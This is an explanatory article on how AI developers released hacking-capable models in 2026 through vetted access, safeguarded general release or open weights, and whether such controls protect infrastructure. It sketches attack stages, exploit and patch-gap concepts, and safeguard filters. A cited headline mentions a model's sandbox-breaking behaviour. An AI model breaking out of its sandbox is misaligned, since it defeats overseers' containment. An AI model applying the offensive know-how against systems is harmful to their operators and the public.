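# Controlled release of dual-use AI models and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

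## Infrastructure attacks, dual-use models and controlled release

Controlled release means making an AI model available only to chosen users, or only with safeguards that its developer enforces. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only roughly fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the scheme, gives two reasons for it: such flaws exist in the software behind banks, medical records and power grids, and other developers would soon have models able to exploit them.

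Some other developers publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. People therefore disagree about whether withholding one model does much to protect power, water, hospitals and other essential services.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

A 2001 US statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United ..." that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Federal policy sorts these systems into 16 sectors. The glossary entry *critical infrastructure sectors* from NIST, the US standards agency, lists sectors including energy, water, healthcare, dams, chemicals, banking, farming and "commercial facilities".

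That covers a very wide range of assets. A federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, of which officials put 88 in the most critical class. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates protection across the sectors, is now narrowing its attention again. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, its acting director, Nick Andersen, spoke of concentrating on the "crown jewels", meaning the particular grid connections or health databases whose failure would do the most harm.

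An "attack on critical infrastructure" can mean a regional blackout or a locked billing computer at a small-town water company, so a claim about such attacks means little unless it is clear which kind is meant. Private firms own much of this infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service points out that federal plans often depend on whether those firms are willing and able to spend money on security up front.

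### How an attack reaches a pump

A water company usually runs two kinds of computer system. Its office network, or information technology (IT), handles email, billing and staff records. Its operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. Office staff can restart a laptop at lunchtime to install an update, and the company replaces the laptop after a few years. A controller may run for decades, and restarting it may mean stopping the pump. Someone who breaks into the office network usually causes a loss of data or working time, whereas a wrong command on the OT side can flood a street or spoil the water. Operators once kept the two systems well apart, but many have since connected them so that engineers can monitor equipment from a desk or from home.

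Now suppose that an attacker wants to stop the company's pumps.

1. *Entry.* The attacker needs a first foothold, nearly always in the office network, because that is the part that touches the internet. A stolen password may be enough. So may a fake email, or a flaw in the gateway through which staff log in remotely.
2. *Movement through the network.* One receptionist's computer is of little use by itself. The attacker looks around, collects more passwords, gains administrator rights and hops from machine to machine.
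3. *Reaching the control equipment.* Somewhere a machine talks to both networks. It might be an engineer's laptop, or a server that copies pump readings to the office. The attacker has to find it and cross there.
4. *Causing an effect.* The attacker must then send commands that this particular plant's equipment will obey, with a result that the staff on duty cannot simply reverse by hand.

"The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for measuring whether a model can carry out a whole attack) built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a sense of how much work the second step involves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The attacker starts inside the network, and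 no defenders fight back. Because the network is corporate, the range tests skill at the office stage of an infrastructure attack but not the ability to attack control equipment.

Attackers can sometimes disrupt a service without going beyond its office systems. A hospital that cannot open its patient records may have to cancel operations even if nobody has tampered with its ventilators. Criminals exploit this by encrypting an organisation's files and demanding payment (ransomware), which takes much less knowledge of the plant than tampering with a valve.

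### Flaws, exploits and the patch gap

Suppose a firm called Brightgate makes the gateway that the water company's staff use to log in from home, and one of its programmers forgot to require a password for one settings page. Ordinary users never visit the page, and the flaw causes no problems for years. Then somebody notices it and writes a short program that opens the page and creates a new administrator account. This program is an exploit, which is working code that uses a flaw to gain control over a system or access to its data.

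While Brightgate does not know about the flaw, the flaw is a *zero-day*, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Suppose a researcher reports it on 1 March, and Brightgate publishes a fix, called a patch, on 20 March. The flaw is then an *N-day*, meaning it is publicly known but many systems still have it. The water company has one technician and is reluctant to cut off remote access, so it doesn't install the patch until 20 June. Its *patch gap*, the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and being installed on a user's system, is 92 days.

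Those 92 days are in one respect more dangerous than the years before them, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software and use the changed lines to find the flaw. The patch protects customers who install it, but it also helps attackers target those who haven't. A model that writes exploits quickly therefore matters even if it never discovers a new flaw.

Zero-days can last for decades. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls. Anyone able to connect to a machine running OpenBSD could have crashed it. Anthropic reported the flaw and the maintainers released a fix, which protected the machines whose owners installed it.

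### Why attackers and defenders want the same model

A dual-use model has skills that serve both defence and attack. The overlap is unusually large in security. Brightgate's own engineers and a criminal gang would both start by searching the gateway's code for a missing check. Both might then write an exploit, which the engineers would use to prove that a suspected flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. Companies also hire "penetration testers" to break into their networks and report how they did it. The engineers' work differs from the gang's only at the end, when the engineers write a patch and the gang runs the exploit against somebody else's machine.

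A request to find and demonstrate flaws in code can thus look the same whoever sends it. Anthropic made this point when it launched a later model, Claude Fable 5, with broad filters on cybersecurity requests. Such filters also block people with legitimate purposes. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the filters in the successor, Fable 5.2, block penetration testing and exploit writing as categories, and organisations that do this work professionally have to apply for a version without those blocks.

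Developers have found it hard to build a model that is good at programming but bad at hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. The Chinese company Z.ai reported on its model page for *GLM-5.3* that the model's cyber ability developed faster than expected with further training. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, removed cyber-related material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the company's own test, described in Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), this weakened the model's cyber ability but left a good deal of it in place.

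### The range of release options

A developer with such a model has several choices, which differ mainly in whether the developer can still monitor use, ban a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

A developer can decline to release a dual-use model at all. It then has no outside users to monitor or ban, and it can alter or shelve the model as it likes, provided nobody steals a copy. However, outside defenders get no help from the model. Mythos was unreleased in March 2026, when *Fortune* revealed that Anthropic was testing it (Nolan, 2026).

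When a developer releases a model to *vetted partners only*, it knows who its users are and keeps all four powers over them. Mythos Preview was released this way, as was GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI put into limited preview on 7 May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Vetted access can extend beyond a few famous firms. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered three tiers of access for which security teams can apply. This arrangement depends on sound vetting and on partners keeping their accounts secure.

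*General release with safeguards* opens the model to everyone through the developer's own service, with refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans to stop misuse. OpenAI chose this approach for its main model (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). With Anthropic's Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, and an older, weaker Claude model answers any they detect. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. The developer can still update or withdraw the model after release, but withdrawal does nothing about exploits that users have already obtained.

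A single model can occupy two places on this range at once. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public gets it with safeguards as Fable 5, and vetted defenders get it with the cyber safeguards lifted as Mythos 5. A developer can also change its position quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic launched Fable 5 publicly less than three months after holding that no existing safeguards were adequate. Anthropic later suspended access to both versions for a time and then restored it. The suspension showed that a developer can withdraw a model after release, but the defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost access along with everyone else.

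These are all closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, which are the model's numerical parameters. If the developer delays publishing the weights, it keeps the same control as with a closed model until then and can still cancel the publication. After publication, the delay no longer restricts anyone. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, the date of Willison's note *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

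Releasing open weights at once leaves no such period. Willison (2026) records in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that Z.ai came close to this with GLM-5.2, which reached paying subscribers on 13 June and everyone else on 16 June. According to AISI, a developer that publishes weights, early or late, permanently loses the ability to detect misuse on other people's machines, control who has access, or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily. It can also publish a safer version later, but nobody has to adopt it.

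Some control remains after an open-weight model is released. Companies that rent out the model can monitor their own customers, and a licence can set terms. Moonshot's licence requires cloud firms with revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement before reselling Kimi K3, according to the technology blog Interconnected. The same post notes that the model needs considerable computing power to run, which will stop someone with only a laptop but probably not a government. The developer still cannot cut off an attacker who has a private copy. This permanence also helps defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data outside, and know that no supplier will switch it off.

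GPT-2, a text generator, is a precedent for staged release. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 for fear of misuse and published it that November, after releasing a series of smaller versions.

### Containing attacks and deterring them

Controlled release might *contain* attacks, meaning that it delays them, makes them less frequent or limits their damage. It might also *deter* attackers, meaning that they choose not to try. A policy can have one of these effects without the other.

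In the water company example, if the company installs Brightgate's patch before a gang has a working exploit, the gang's attack fails and is contained. If the gang drops the plan because it thinks failure or prison is likely, it is deterred. If Anthropic bans the gang's account but the gang downloads an equally capable open-weight model the same afternoon, the ban delays the gang by only an afternoon. If the gang moves on to the next town's water company, the first company is safer but infrastructure as a whole is not.

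Deterrence can exist without any containment. A government might be able to shut down a rival's power grid but refrain because it fears retaliation. Andersen, at CISA, is not counting on such restraint; he warned that "Civilian critical infrastructure is no longer off limits". Anthropic's stated aim for the filters on Fable 5 is an example of containment. It wants any remaining workarounds to be so slow and costly that it can catch people before they use them at scale.

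Containment through delay depends on two lengths of time. The *capability gap* is the time between one developer's model reaching a level of skill and another developer's model reaching it. The *head start* is the time during which defenders can use a capability that most attackers lack. The head start is shorter than the gap if attackers get into the restricted model early, or if the defenders who need it most never receive access. Even a long head start protects a water company only if someone uses that time to find the flaw in its systems and a technician installs the patch.

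The two claims also call for different evidence. Containment should affect measurable outcomes, such as successful break-ins, hours of lost service and days taken to patch, but a decision not to attack leaves no trace in logs. A few months without a detected attack might mean that attackers have given up, or that they already have access and are waiting to use it.

### Releases in 2026

The dates below show when each model first became available, with a separate date for the weights if the developer published them later. The dates for the three most recent launches come from Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*, Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* and Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

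| Date (2026) | Model and developer | Release type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Vetted partners only | Anthropic |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5, OpenAI | General release with safeguards | OpenAI |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic | General release with safeguards | Axios |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | Vetted partners only | Axios |
| 13 June; weights 16 June | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Open weights, almost at once | Willison |
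| 16 July; weights 27 July | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Open weights after a delay | Interconnected, Willison |
| 14 August; weights after two weeks of evaluation | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Open weights after a delay | Business Standard, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |
| 23 October; weights 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI | Open weights after a delay | Metro Libre, Mint |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic | General release with safeguards | Mediasat |
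| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic | Vetted partners only | Mediasat |

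## The case for giving defenders access first

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that rivals are catching up, and neither expects to keep strong hacking models out of attackers' hands permanently. They argue for giving defenders access first because of what defenders can get done in the meantime. The aim is containment, so the argument holds even if no attacker is deterred.

### The argument

Delaying a model's public release might favour defenders, because fixing a flaw can take longer than exploiting it. Suppose a developer publishes a model that can spot the missing password check in the login gateway made by Brightgate, the imaginary company, and that Brightgate and a criminal gang both get the model on the same morning. The gang needs only a working exploit and might have one by evening. Brightgate has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and test it, which took 19 days in the earlier example.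 The water company then took another 92 days to install the patch.

Now suppose Brightgate gets the model on 7 April 2026, the gang doesn't, and Brightgate finds the flaw that day. At the same pace, the water company has its patch by 27 July. A gang that gets an equivalent model in August is too late to exploit this flaw against the company. Defence involves more slow steps than attack, so defenders should gain more from a few months' delay.

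The argument has four premises:

1. One developer reaches a new level of hacking skill months before the others.
2. During those months, most attackers cannot match that skill by themselves and cannot get into the restricted model.
3. Defenders can find and fix the flaws that matter before the months run out.
4. The developer has given access to the defenders who are in a position to do this.

If all four premises are true, some attacks will fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The premises don't have to be true everywhere, since a patch that reaches half of Brightgate's customers still protects that half. The second premise looks weakest when the attacker is a government, because a large intelligence service may already employ some of the few people who can outdo Mythos Preview. The defenders' head start is therefore mostly over criminals and less capable states.

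Anthropic put a figure on the first premise in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), which forecast that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That means between December 2026 and June 2027, roughly 8 to 14 months after the first partners got access. The forecast is about many companies, but an attacker needs a model from only one, which could come sooner. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* in August that the hacking skills of open-weight models were already only a few months behind the frontier, which he took as a reason for defenders to hurry.

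### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner named this kind of window an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It is the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues that although training the best model keeps getting more expensive, matching any fixed level of skill keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. Helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of skill, so that ability will spread. A government that tried to stop this permanently would have to watch more and more people and smaller and smaller computers, with less and less success. Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt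 and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed lasting restrictions. She thinks these would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

She does favour a temporary delay, and sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private for a while, which postpones the buffer's end. Better forecasting and testing make it start earlier, because people can begin preparing once they see clearly what is coming.

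Much of this preparation need not involve AI. Toner suggests teaching infrastructure operators about the threats they will soon face and planning how to recover from a major attack, though she describes these ideas as a non-expert's sketches. A water company that has practised running its pumps by hand will lose less in an attack, whichever AI model the attacker used.

Toner acknowledges that this might not work. The buffer might be too short, or overhauling infrastructure operators' security might be too difficult. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would eliminate the buffer for that skill.

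*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is a forerunner of this idea. It argued that controlling who develops and obtains AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. It concluded that societies should also work on reducing the harm an AI capability does once it has spread.

### Differential access

A developer still has to decide who may use the model during the buffer. *Differential access* means shaping access to AI hacking skills so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do, which involves helping defenders as well as blocking misuse. Its proponents complain that developers tend to ask how a skill could do harm and then restrict it, without asking which defenders could safely use it. They set out three approaches, which become more restrictive as the model becomes more capable.

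*Promote Access* suits models with modest hacking capabilities, or capabilities no better than those of models anyone can already download. The developer makes such a model widely available, perhaps by publishing its weights, and may also offer money or training to defenders who otherwise wouldn't adopt it. The drawback is that nobody oversees what people do with it.

*Manage Access* is for medium and higher risks. The developer checks who its customers are and sorts them into tiers. An operating-system maker might get the model with minimal safeguards, a small security firm might get it with some safeguards relaxed, and the general public would get it with all safeguards on. This takes a lot of work, and the checks can delay legitimate defenders.

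Proponents reserve *Deny by Default* for models with extremely dangerous skills, such as one that gives a small criminal gang the hacking ability of a state, or one that exploits flaws so quickly that the usual process of reporting and patching them breaks down. Only a select few defenders get access, under continuous monitoring. The developer is still supposed to look for ways to help everyone else. For instance, it could let a government use the model to stage mock attacks on hospitals and utilities that request them, so that these organizations learn their weaknesses without having access to the model.

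To choose between the three, a developer tests the model on several kinds of hacking task and goes by its highest score. A model with an apprentice's skill at one task and a state's skill at another counts as state-level. The developer then considers how important each possible user is and how well they can keep the model secure. Software suppliers and security firms rank high because their work protects many others. In the example above, the water company did not need to use the model itself because Brightgate had it.

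The approach also takes into account that rivals may catch up. Once freely available models match the restricted one, the case for restriction weakens, and the developer may do better to get as many defenders as possible to use its model.

### Project Glasswing

The first version of Project Glasswing came close to Deny by Default. Anthropic's launch partners were mostly technology and security companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got Mythos Preview. None of the named partners operates a power station or waterworks, but many of these facilities use the partners' software.

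The partners were to use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic priced it at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, and committed up to $100 million in credits to cover the partners' usage. It also pledged to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry, but its public description of the programme lists no requirement for partners to report what they find. Some do so anyway. Dragos, which specialises in protecting OT, said it would contribute its findings to Anthropic's aggregated reporting. In October, Anthropic announced that partners had found more than 100,000 flaws. That figure came from a survey of a limited number of partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic believes the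 true total is much higher. Incomplete reporting makes the third premise harder for outsiders to check.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. They included operators of essential services in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors that Anthropic said had been poorly represented in the first group. Many vendors whose code other organisations rely on also joined. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

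Anthropic did not publish the names, but SecurityWeek reported that several members had identified themselves, including Hitachi, the telecoms company BT and the security firm Tenable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, citing the *Financial Times*. Dragos said it joined because most AI tools for finding flaws have been developed around IT systems rather than the OT systems that infrastructure relies on.

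In the June announcement, Anthropic also said it would steadily move its support towards verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. These steps had replaced finding flaws as the bottleneck.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Admitting them in batches of 150 would take a very long time, while general release would reach them all. A week after that statement, Anthropic judged its safeguards strong enough to launch Fable 5.

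Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ only in what their safeguards allow. The filters on Fable 5 cover writing exploits and other stages of a break-in, such as scouting a network and moving through it. According to Anthropic, they passed requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions and notified the user each time. In Anthropic's tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to bypass them.

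Another filter is meant to detect *distillation*, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. If the filter works, it helps preserve the capability gap that the first premise depends on.

Existing Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its product for scanning code and suggesting patches, and said that security companies would soon build the model into their own tools (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Defenders who are not chosen partners can therefore benefit from the model through a product.

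In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had relaxed the safeguards on its less capable models for vetted security teams. The result, the Cyber Verification Program, is closer to Manage Access. Every tier now includes Mythos models, and Anthropic adjusts the safeguards for each tier. Former Glasswing members moved into the top tier, where Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member.

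### OpenAI's programmes

Anthropic first gave access to partners it had picked, while OpenAI preferred published criteria that anyone might meet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported in April that OpenAI wanted to use objective tests, including identity checks, and to admit legitimate users of every size.

This programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, relaxes a model's refusals for people who pass the checks. OpenAI illustrated the levels of access in May with a publicly known flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. The same model wrote one for a verified defender, along with a vulnerable server to test it on. It still refused to run the exploit against a live address, but offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the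 version for specialised work, carried out the attack on a test service. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much better at hacking.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for jobs such as developing exploits. OpenAI tested how often each would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, did so 95% of the time. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 1.5% of the time, and Blue access raised that only to 2%.

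Days before the launch, OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has since released Astra and relaxes its refusals only for Red customers.

OpenAI vets both the applicant and the account. An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal than a password. Individuals cannot apply for Red. An approved organisation must turn on access for particular staff or projects, and OpenAI forbids it to resell access or use it on systems it has no permission to test. The most capable specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval, and requests must come from approved internet addresses.

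| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Also authorised penetration testing | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Testing safety-critical systems such as power grids, with the fewest restrictions | A small group of authorised organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individuals |
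| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Exploit development, penetration testing | Organisations |

Access alone does not produce patches, and large numbers of AI-written flaw reports can overwhelm the volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an attempt to address both problems. OpenAI provides credits and model access, and engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits do much of the work. They reproduce each suspected flaw, discard duplicates and false alarms, and write patches in the project's preferred form. Maintainers see the results only after this work is done, and they decide which patches to accept. The first participants included Python and cURL, a tool for transferring data. By 22 June the team had worked on 19 projects and merged dozens of patches.

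### Small utilities and poorer countries

One objection to the fourth premise is that the defenders who got access first were some of the richest companies in the world, while a small-town water company has one technician and no security team. Proponents of differential access accept that restriction can widen this gap. Part of their answer is the Brightgate argument that a supplier with access protects customers without it. This works for flaws in the supplier's code if the customer installs the patch, but it doesn't fix a weak password on the water company's own server or a forgotten connection between its office network and its pumps.

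OpenAI has gone furthest in offering direct help. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and technical support, with water companies and grid operators among the first to receive it. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps US state and local bodies with cybersecurity, gives hands-on help to an initial group of public-sector and water defenders. OpenAI had already offered technical assistance and up to $1 million in free credits to states and utilities affected by attacks on US water systems. A week after the $1 billion pledge, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) promised half-price Blue access to every verified US government body, including local and tribal ones.

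OpenAI's $1 billion is worth somewhat less to defenders than the figure suggests, because it is credit for the company's own products. OpenAI wants customers to use it up within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak*. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source software also consists of usage credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can help a technician find out what is wrong, but they don't pay for a second technician or a replacement controller. OpenAI concedes that access is useful only with training and support. In its August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, it asks governments to fund essential services that lack the staff or budget to act.

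The case is weaker so far for poorer countries. They benefit from patches to widely used software such as Python, whoever found the flaws, but direct access has mostly been promised rather than delivered. Anthropic said in June that it intended to extend its geographical reach much further, and OpenAI said in September that it would extend its subsidies from the United States to partner countries within weeks. Foreign users' access also depends on the US government. A US export control directive led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and when the government relented, Mythos 5 was restored to a set of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A hospital in another country that relied on the model might have had to wait longer.

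## The case that restricting one model achieves little or backfires

Critics of controlled release mostly agree that defenders need good tools early. They doubt that withholding Mythos Preview kept such tools from attackers, and several think it did harm by keeping the model from other defenders. These arguments don't depend on each other, so someone could believe that Mythos Preview was far ahead of every other model in April 2026 and still think Anthropic should have released it.

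### Finding the same flaws with public models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a handful of old flaws that the model had found and maintainers had since fixed. That month, two security companies tried to find the same flaws with models anyone could use.

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, reports tests by AISLE, the company he founded. Anthropic had showcased a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an outsider take full control of any machine running its file-sharing service. The faulty code set aside 128 bytes of memory, used 32 of them, and then copied in a credential of up to 400 bytes without checking that it would fit. Fort gave eight models only the function containing this code, told them it handled data arriving from the network, and asked them to assess its security in a single reply, without tools. All eight found the flaw,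 including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder because it arises when the difference between two numbers grows too large for the code to compare them properly. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, reconstructed the whole chain of errors, and Kimi K2 reconstructed part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, wrongly classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort calls this unevenness a jagged frontier. Skill at security work doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size or price, and no model in his tests was best at everything.

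Readers objected that Fort had done the hard part for the models. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to finding a needle in a single straw instead of a haystack. Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on what the models would manage alone, partly because some prompts hinted at the kind of error to look for. Another reader noticed that one small model still reported the FreeBSD flaw after it was fixed. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions of the code. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18. At that rate, 10,000 sound functions would produce nearly 6,700 false alarms. The rate for ordinary code is probably lower, because a newly repaired function looks much like a broken one, but somebody would still have to check every alarm.

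AISLE answered part of the objection with its next experiment. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that gives a cheap model one whole file at a time, then has the model review its own findings. Given the full 1,653-line FreeBSD file, GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs and correctly cleared the repaired version in all three. AISLE then ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, over roughly 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the system. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the model's own review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 ranked highest and found several real bugs, one of which a FreeBSD maintainer soon confirmed. The weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100.

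So a cheap model can find some unknown flaws without any hint about where to look. It might not have brought the flaw Anthropic showcased to anyone's attention, though, because nobody would have read a suspected flaw ranked 200th. Fort also expects such a simple scanner to miss many of the subtler flaws his company has found by other means.

The second company, Vidoc Security, used stronger models. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes giving five of Anthropic's examples to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both closed models on general sale. Vidoc chose the file, the model divided it into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk and could look up other files.

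| Software with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan (encryption) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 0 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg (video) | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption) | Partial | Partial |

A "partial" result could be quite close to correct. In the best wolfSSL run, the model noticed a missing check in the right place but misunderstood what an attacker could do with it. Each file cost less than $30 to scan. At $30 a file, scanning FreeBSD's whole kernel would cost about $1 million, so knowing which file to scan would save a lot of money.

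### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Neither company produced a working exploit, and Vidoc didn't try to. Fort asked his models how they would attack FreeBSD, given that the full attack needed more than 1,000 bytes and the flaw left room for about 304. Mythos Preview had solved this problem by splitting the attack across 15 separate requests. None of Fort's models suggested that, but several proposed other solutions, which AISLE did not test.

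The same distinction limits what Semgrep, a maker of code-scanning tools, showed in June. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) compared models on a common flaw in websites. Suppose a customer of the water company changes the account number in the address of a billing page and sees a neighbour's bill, because the site never checks whose bill it is. Semgrep gave each model a set of real applications with such flaws and scored it with a measure called F1:

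F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports. If the code contains twenty flaws and the model reports ten, of which seven are real, its precision is 70%, its recall is 35% and its F1 is about 47%.

In Semgrep's test, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, at about $0.17 per flaw found. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models. The other open-weight models scored well below GLM-5.2, at 17% to 23%. Semgrep's own software, which lists a site's pages and then directs a model to each one, raised GPT-5.5's score from 20% to 61%. That supports AISLE's view that the system around a model can matter more than the model. But Semgrep ran the test once, on one kind of flaw, and despite the title it did not test Mythos.

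Semgrep's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that Mythos was impressive for producing working exploits at scale, never for detection, and that "Nothing open-weight is close to that". *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature in June, at least about exploits. Dennison still thinks restriction has a limited effect, because it does nothing about the open-weight models people have already downloaded.

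The best estimate of how far ahead Mythos Preview was comes from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, an independent research group. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead. If the trend had continued, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. The 7-month estimate measures how early the capability arrived, and a rival could take more or less time to match it.

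Epoch AI could not measure the jump in finding flaws as neatly, because models already scored close to the maximum on the available tests. Instead, it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed. The count exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. Mythos Preview may have caused the rise, but so may the credits that Anthropic gave its partners to search for flaws. The maintainers of cURL had already scanned their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools. Elsewhere, Epoch AI found signs that it raised fewer false alarms than its predecessors and was better at judging how serious a flaw was.

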